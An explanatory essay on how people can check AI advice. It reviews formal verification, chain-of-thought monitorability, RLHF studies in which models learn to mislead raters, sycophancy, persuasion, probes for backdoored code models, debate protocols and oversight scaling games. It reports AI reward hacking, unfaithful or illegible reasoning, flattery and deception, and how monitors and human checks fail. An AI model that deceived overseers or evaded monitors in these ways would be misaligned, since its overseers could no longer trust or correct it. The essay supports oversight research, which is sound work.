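Advice that rests on a very long argument can therefore still be checked if somebody can state formally what the advice claims and produce a formal proof of it. Until recently, producing the proof took too much work for most purposes. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, from 2025, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks. Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura says that AI then formalised it in 11 days.

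The need for a formal statement is much harder to remove. Some practical questions have one. Engineers use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, and Mehta mentions researchers in France who have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A proof can show that such software follows a formal version of the benefit rules, but a person who knows the law has to confirm that the formal version matches it. If that version runs to thousands of lines, its length again makes checking difficult.

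A formal proof could give the water company some help. If an AI system rewrote its 40,000-page derivation in Lean, Lean's kernel could confirm that the recommended dose follows from the assumptions. Those assumptions might include 300 measured quantities, such as how fast the inhibitor coats old iron. The chemist would then need to check those figures and the formal statement, but not the 40,000 pages, and she might finish in time for March.

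But suppose the company had asked whether to treat the water at all or to replace the pipes. The argument might also run to thousands of pages. It would draw on forecasts of population and interest rates, on what residents would put up with, and on how much a child's health is worth compared with a lower water bill. Many of its steps would make the next one likely without proving it, and small doubts can add up over a long chain of such steps. A kernel could check the arithmetic but not whether the forecasts were reasonable or the final balance was fair, so somebody would have to read and judge those parts.

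## Reasoning that cannot be inspected

The 40,000-page derivation at least included every step. Suppose instead that the AI system sends the water company one line, "use a phosphate inhibitor at 1.2 milligrams per litre", which a neural network computed through billions of multiplications. The chemist can read the answer in a second, but there may be nothing she can read to learn how the system reached it.

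In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. For example, a colleague's calculation is opaque to a chemist until she reads his notes. A process is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

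That reason is largely about size, so Alpöge's proof, at 17 million lines, would be opaque too. But a long proof isn't necessarily opaque, since anyone can open a line of this one and find the rule that justifies it. Engineers can also print any single multiplication in a neural network, with its inputs and result, but the printout doesn't show what the multiplication contributes to the case for phosphate. Whether a process is opaque depends largely on which of its elements count as relevant, and Humphreys allows that this varies with the reader. One mathematician may regard a step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

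Some checks still work when an AI's reasoning can't be inspected. The company could still run its street trial, but it couldn't check the AI's argument, which it would need to do if it had to decide in March and the trial ended in June.

### The text a model writes before answering

Many recent language models are "reasoning models", which write a long text that people can read, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it, they try out approaches, record intermediate results and correct mistakes. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of what the chain of thought looks like.

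*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can be part of the model's computation. The paper has 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which writes one token at a time and passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a high layer can reach a lower one only through the tokens the model writes. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 100 layers performs one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model can't finish it in one pass through the layers and has to write down intermediate results. The text then serves as its working memory. People can usually read it because the model learned from human writing and tends to use words as people do, although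 nothing in the design forces it to.

This is encouraging for advice, because the harder a question is, the more the model needs to write out its reasoning to answer it. When a question is easy enough to answer in a single pass, the model doesn't need the written reasoning, which may have little to do with how it got its answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that models that can do more between one word and the next will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

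To serve as evidence, the text has to be both legible, meaning that the reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. A clear paragraph about the acidity of the water would be legible but unfaithful if the system chose phosphate because the question happened to mention a phosphate supplier.

Korbak and colleagues mainly want to catch misbehaviour, which is easier than checking advice. Models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor only has to detect that phrase. To check advice, the chemist has to follow the whole argument and fill in the steps the model left out.

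### How readable and how faithful the text is

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the faithfulness of models' chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought included the hint. The hint appeared 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

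Someone who read only the text would therefore have missed what influenced the answer in most cases. But a model can take a hint without a long calculation, so the experiment tested whether the model tends to write its reasoning down, not whether it needs to. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general and suggest other tests. In one, researchers alter the text and see whether the answer changes. If they reversed a sentence about how phosphate affects lead and the model still recommended phosphate, the recommendation probably didn't depend on that sentence.

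In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose compared 14 models and found that most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes reasoned in text that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seemed to help. But when models attempted the same question repeatedly, the less legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right, which leaves the purpose of the illegible text unclear.

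A text can also be hard to follow even when each sentence is clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a coherent text may skip critical reasoning that only a strong model can fill in. On this view, legibility depends on the capability gap, and a stronger AI system might be able to follow a page that a chemist can't. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring both legibility and "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. Using a capable language model as the scorer makes it practical to repeat the test for every new model, but the scorer may not notice missing reasoning that the chemist would need.

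Training could make a model's working text harder to read or a less accurate record of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward only the final answer, nothing keeps the text in ordinary English. Developers could reward clear, sensible-looking reasoning directly, but the model would then learn to write text that looks sensible, which may reflect its real reasoning less well.

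In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. It also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when monitoring has become less sensitive, just as the outmatched checker would be slow to notice advice getting worse. Other OpenAI alignment tests also favour Astra. The monitorability finding concerns only one pair of models, and OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research.

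### Reasoning without text

Some designs would let models reason without writing text. Each time a model writes a token, it reduces a long list of internal numbers, a vector, to a single choice from its vocabulary. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits. These figures are illustrative, but the difference explains why engineers might want to feed the vector back into the model instead of the token. The model could then carry out long calculations without writing anything, and the argument that models must write out their reasoning to solve hard problems would no longer apply. Korbak and colleagues cite research models of this kind from 2024 and 2025.

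A milder change is the looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before each word. In the simplified example, four passes through 100 layers would allow 400 steps between words instead of 100. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses this technique and that several AI safety experts were alarmed. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could see none of a model's reasoning steps. Looping had not necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning in words may have to compete with companies that don't.

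### Explanations written afterwards

A model that reasons entirely in vectors could still write the chemist an explanation if she asked. The explanation might have little to do with how the model reached its answer, but that could matter less than it seems.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a solution. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the report or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They don't need to know how the system found the path or whether it would describe its search truthfully.

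The usual explanations in this research instead show which features influenced the AI, for example by highlighting the words that led it to classify a film review as positive. Fok and Weld give the example of a review that praises the special effects at length and ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted praise faithfully shows why the system answered "positive", but it also makes the wrong answer look well supported. A right answer may also come with a bad explanation, and then the person either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

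Fok and Weld sorted earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and looked for cases where the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Their table covers 29 study settings:

| | Settings | Result for person and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | Better than either alone in all 5 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 24 | No such gain in 21. In the other 3, people did as well without the explanation |

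The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations, and there were only five successes. Their account still makes sense of otherwise confusing findings, including studies in which even poor explanations increased trust in the AI.

They also show that an adviser needs little trust when people can verify its answers. In their example, Avery classifies images correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%. An AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise when it is right. If they accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work alone, Avery's accuracy rises to 82% and Blake's to 55%.

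A maze path is a certificate, so it has the same limits as other certificates. Fok and Weld suggest that people could judge which of three exits is nearest if the system drew the shortest path to each. This would work only if people could also tell that each path was the shortest, which is the same problem the delivery company faced.

By this reasoning, the chemist can ignore faithfulness whenever the explanation is a complete argument from premises she can check. The advice to replace the pipes isn't supported by such an argument. She would be weighing considerations, so she would want to know whether the stated ones led the system to its advice and what it had left out. Faithfulness matters most for advice like this, which she can't verify outright.

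### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't distinguish right answers from convincing ones, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer. In another task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. The table shows how often people rejected wrong answers before and after the training, with unsure judgements counted as rejections.

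| Task | Change in approval | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. They also wrote tangled programs that failed many of the official tests but passed the few simple tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

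*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a while a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered, and the reward model never saw the passages, so training could not reward answers for being correct. Chandna and colleagues restored the text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

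They had the resources to test only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human study. When they went back to cutting long inputs but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original study. Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long inputs is common and that real raters don't have time to consult long documents either.

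The criticism seems right about ordinary training, where a developer would try to give both models the text they need. But the reply suggests another use for the result. A reward model that has never seen the passage can judge only how an answer sounds, like a person who is past the verification threshold. The experiment gives little evidence of how often people end up in that position, but it is a reasonable model of what training does once they are there.

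*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a test about marketing products, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot extremely flattering. It told a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was so easy to see, but subtler errors would have been harder to notice.

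### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) shows how convincing a model can be when someone asks it to persuade. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Although the debaters chose the topics and had cash incentives, the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by about four points. In a separate experiment, an AI system got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, while professional canvassers got them to give about 7 pence more.

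The AI systems' advantage over coached debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

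The most worrying result for checking advice is that people's sense of whether a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). These were survey participants having a conversation, and nobody had asked them to look anything up, so a chemist with a reason to check would presumably do better. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then a company may already have signed the contract. Limiting the length and pace of advice might reduce the pressure on the person who receives it, but the study did not test whether this would also help that person spot false claims.

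### What selection does to the detection rate

Training a system on human approval can lower the detection rate even if the system learns no new ways to persuade. Suppose 20 of every 100 recommendations the chemist receives are wrong. Ten contain arithmetic slips, which she catches 90% of the time, and ten misjudge a reaction in old iron, which she catches 10% of the time, so her overall detection rate is 50%. The developers now train the system to stop producing whatever she rejects, and for simplicity she never rejects good advice.

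| | Wrong advice left | Share of all advice that is wrong | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 slips, 10 misjudgements | 20% | 50% |
| After one round | 1 slip, 9 misjudgements | 11% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 0.1 slips, 8.1 misjudgements | 9% | 11% |

The chemist is as skilled as she was at the start. The errors she could see have gone, so the ones that remain are mostly those she misses. In general, if m is the average probability that she catches a piece of wrong advice, and s is the average of the squares of those probabilities, her detection rate after one round is

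(m − s) / (1 − m)

Because s is never smaller than m², this can't exceed m, and it equals m only if all the errors are equally easy to catch. In the example m is 0.5 and s is 0.41, which gives 0.18.

The advice has improved, so the company may be better off overall. But the checks are now much less useful, and the company might not find out. Lin and colleagues recommend testing with planted errors, but if the company planted the old mixture of slips and misjudgements, the chemist would still catch 50% of them. The example also optimistically assumes that training only removes errors. A system that gains approval by sounding right may produce new errors that also sound right. The detection rate can then fall while the advice gets no better, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

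### Looking inside the model

If the text is unreliable, researchers might read the model's internal activity directly, which is the aim of interpretability. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues judged that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents. Progress since then includes the lens that Gurnee and colleagues used to find words for concepts in a model's activity.

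Such tools can already help to test whether a text is faithful. If the explanation is about acidity but the most active concept inside the model is the name of a supplier, the chemist has reason to doubt it. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, between the parts of a text that a monitor rates as important and the parts that tools for looking inside the model flag. Finding no mismatch would prove less, because the lens can't show most of the processing. A water company that rents its AI system over the internet can't look inside it, so it would have to rely on the developer's report.

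Interpretability can't yet give the chemist a substitute for the missing argument, and the simpler goal of detecting wrong answers from a model's internal activity is also difficult. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, the probe could tell a flawed program from a sound one about 99% of the time when given one of each. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. One likely reason is that the deliberately trained model had an internal signal for writing the flawed version, while the other had no signal marking its mistakes. If the water company's system is simply wrong about the chemistry of old iron, a probe for deception would not detect the error.

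## How far machine assistance extends human checking

The water company could ask other AI systems to help its chemist. One might summarise the 40,000 pages for her, another might look for errors, and another might argue that the recommendation is wrong. Such help can let a person check much more than she could alone, as programs that check formal proofs have shown. It raises the verification threshold, and would remove it altogether if every more capable adviser came with equally capable helpers that people had good reason to rely on.

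### Splitting a question into parts

Helpers can divide a question into smaller ones. Whether to add phosphate depends on whether the lead comes from the pipes, whether phosphate forms a coating in this water, what it does to old iron and what it costs. Helpers can divide each of these questions again, until a person can answer every remaining question directly. The chemist then has to judge only whether the answers to the four main questions support the recommendation.

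If every question divides into ten and the helpers do this five times over, the whole tree contains 111,111 questions. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about nine years, which is no faster than reading the derivation. The method therefore saves time only if machines answer nearly all of them. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes describes how developers might train such machines, in a scheme called iterated distillation and amplification:

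1. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. The person takes on larger questions and passes the parts to copies of this model.
3. A new model learns to imitate the person and the copies working as a team.
4. The person passes parts of still larger questions to copies of the new model, and the process repeats.

Each round lets a single model stand in for a tree one level deeper, while the person still only divides a question and combines the answers. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes the hope behind his related research, which uses debate, that any answer people rely on will trace back to something a human fully understood.

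### Whether enough help would let a person check anything

Dividing a question helps only if the reasoning behind the answer can be split into pieces that people can follow. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are beyond human understanding.

Any computer above a low minimum of ability can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Christiano conjectures that people have a similar minimum, and that a person above it could check anything with enough help. He calls this universality. More precisely, a question-answering system, such as the chemist and her helpers, is universal if it is always better informed than any computation simpler than itself. If the adviser's calculation took account of a reaction in old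 iron, a universal team would know about the reaction. It would also know about any plan in the calculation to trick the team.

Even if the conjecture is true, people might not be able to check advice in time to use it. Any club player can check an entry in the seven-piece chess tables, but a million players would need about 800 years to check them all. A company with a limited budget would still face a threshold, even if its staff could check any single idea.

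The conjecture may also be false. A programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain comes from years of examples, and it may not divide into parts small enough to hand to somebody else. In a summary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky objects that he can't see any concrete version of Christiano's scheme whose parts all work at the same time. He thinks Christiano's answer to one difficulty tends to make another worse. Neither has a proof, and small experiments are unlikely to settle a claim about teams of unlimited size.

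### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person decides which has won. Debate has an advantage over dividing a question into smaller ones because the judge needs to look at only one path through the tree of possible arguments.

In chess, proving that a move wins can take billions of lines of play, but a debate between two systems can let a judge who knows only the rules check the claim by following a single game. One system plays the side that is supposed to win and the other defends. If both play perfectly, the game ends in checkmate exactly when the claim is true.

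*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system, the coder, has written a large change to a program, and another, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that calls a shared library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can decide this point by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

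The theory behind debate is strong. According to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), the original debate paper showed that a judge with limited time can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with limited memory and enough time. Barnes and Christiano later extended the result to a larger class by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about the later debate, so the opponent can't safely change what it meant by an earlier statement.

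Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, which isn't true of real debaters. If two chess engines debated whether Black was winning in the championship position with the 370-move mate, the engine playing Black might fail to find the mate, and the judge would wrongly conclude that there wasn't one.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, on physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They found several problems and fixed most of them. For example, if an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater gives it 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer will prefer the dishonest debater 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities over many claims.

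They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its prime factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none at X or above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If she could always tell, she could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and so break a code that people believe to be secure.

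The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side considers sound and the other suspects is flawed but can't say where. A judge who could examine every step wouldn't need a debate, but if an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who examines 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake.

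Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that searching her proof for mistakes is much easier than searching the possible factors, so finding no mistake is stronger evidence than finding no factor. But in their physics debates, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, and saw no general way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments were long too. Two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. When the debaters gave probabilities for the smallest claims, their largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of such a claim, which is probably too much to ask.

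They conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater could have verified in full, or arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes. They consider this a serious loss because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something, but can much less often write out an argument in which a layperson could check every step. An expert's own argument is short because it relies on her concepts, and her confidence in those concepts may come from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when an AI system's own calculation is quite short, the version that people could judge may be too long for the system to produce.

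### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid asking the honest debater to find the flaw. They give the two AI systems different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator says how likely the prover's claims are to be true. In outline, each round goes like this:

1. The prover divides the current claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to them.
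3. The prover collects a reward if these probabilities contradict the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, provided the prover correctly predicted whether that was too high or too low. A wrong prediction costs the prover.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the next round is about that claim.

In the last round, a person judges a very small claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's estimate was from the person's answer.

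Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can assign each part an equal chance of being the false one. Each part then has a 90% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all ten are true. If the prover challenges the 90% estimate for one part as too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when the part is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the obfuscation doesn't help it.

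But suppose all ten parts are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same answer. It is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each part, so the honest prover gains just 0.1 by objecting to one of them. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error falls to one percentage point. The protocol therefore multiplies the rewards in each round, so that catching a small error late in the debate makes up for earlier losses.

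This works efficiently only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of changing. In the ten-part example, where every part must be true, ρ is 10. They contrast arguments like this with a claim about what most studies of a drug have found. If 200 of 300 studies support the drug, about 50 of the 200 would have to be worthless before it lost its majority. Because 50 is a quarter of 200, the chance of losing the majority is at most about four times the chance that any one supporting study is worthless. So ρ is only about 4, for any number of studies split in the same proportion.

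Getting a clear training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. If the designers choose a small ρ and the only argument the prover can find is less stable than this ρ requires, the protocol rejects it, even if it is right. The protocol cannot distinguish right from wrong among such arguments, so in the earlier model's terms, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because an honest estimator can still win against wrong arguments. A company would get fewer answers but wouldn't be misled by the ones it got.

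The guarantee also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every smaller question that could come up. The result holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator may also need a lot of computing power, because the bound on how much it needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each division. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

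The proof shows that a good estimator of this size exists by describing a procedure for constructing it, but nobody could run that procedure because it uses the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer no experiments. Their 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

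Some of the water company's evidence is probably stable. If forty towns have tried phosphate, the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. The long derivation is more like the ten parts that must all be true, because one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require formal proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate only for evidence that is uncertain but plentiful.

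### How oversight changes with the capability gap

None of these theorems shows how much a given gap in ability reduces the chance of catching a mistake. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. They borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If the overseer has rating E_G in a particular game and the overseen system has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

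1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is 0 and the overseer's chance of success is 1/2. The chance falls to about 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, 1/11 (about 9%) at 400 points, and 1/101 (about 1%) at 800 points. Because the decline is steady, there is no point at which oversight suddenly fails.

These ratings describe skill in one game, and general ability may or may not improve that skill. Engels and colleagues suppose that the relationship follows a line with a plateau at each end. If g is a system's general rating, its rating in the game is

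- E₁, when g is below a minimum g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, when g is above g₂

Below a general ability of g₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to matter, like a toddler at chess. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, the player has mastered the game, so extra ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent.

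To test the curve, Engels and colleagues had language models write programs for a counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then add enough to reach 21. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning totals. Once the models discovered the best strategy, greater general ability no longer improved their ratings.

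The upper plateau explains why some tasks have no verification threshold. If both sides have mastered a game, making the overseen system more capable doesn't change either rating, so the overseer's chance of winning stays the same. Checking prime factors is one such task, since anyone with a program that multiplies correctly has mastered it. But the overseer's chance of winning may still be low if the game favours the overseen side.

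Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games, each representing a kind of oversight. As a rough measure of general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models have argued | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
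| Mafia | Identify the one player in a group who has a secret role | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, the overseen faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained in a simulated story | Overseers improve, the overseen stay about the same | 9.4% |

The last column is for nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success and choose the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

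Dividing oversight into more steps sometimes makes it more likely to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system with the same general ability, and both sides gain a point of skill for each point of general ability. Overseeing a system 400 points more able then succeeds 50% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer has no initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps less than 6%.

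Debate's success rate of 51.7% is only 1.7 points above what a judge would get by tossing a coin. In a single choice between two equally likely answers, being right 51.7% of the time would put the detection rate only about three points above the false-alarm rate. The other games had much lower success rates, but a player who acts at random almost never wins them. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

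The percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps of oversight, and the multiplication assumes that steps are independent, which real ones might not be. The games were simple, and the models played their roles because they were instructed to. Language models replaced people throughout, so the study doesn't show how well a person would do.

### Experiments with human judges

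In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), participants checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual mistakes. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

Even so, combining the fact-checker with people was more accurate than using either alone. The fact-checker answered each question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

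Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Accuracy clearly improved only when people saw the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the fact-checker was right, but lowered their accuracy when it was wrong. With the quotations alone and a majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

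One of the nine was a short form of debate, in which people saw two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts. It neither helped nor hurt, and people may have ignored it. The two sides couldn't answer each other, so the result is weak evidence about debates that narrow a dispute down to one small point.

By a later round, practice had raised the average accuracy of unaided individuals to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy. Assistance that helps new reviewers may therefore hinder experienced ones.

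*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar danger in other tasks. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

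Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy changed little, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes.

| | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Question in parts (Gemini) |
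|---|---|---|
| People right where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People right where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

If a right answer where the model was wrong counts as catching an error, the detection rate fell by 16 points with the three answers and by 14 with the divided question. The false alarm rate also fell, but by less, so the gap between the two rates narrowed in both cases. These figures compare groups and don't come from a controlled experiment, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that the assistance caused the change.

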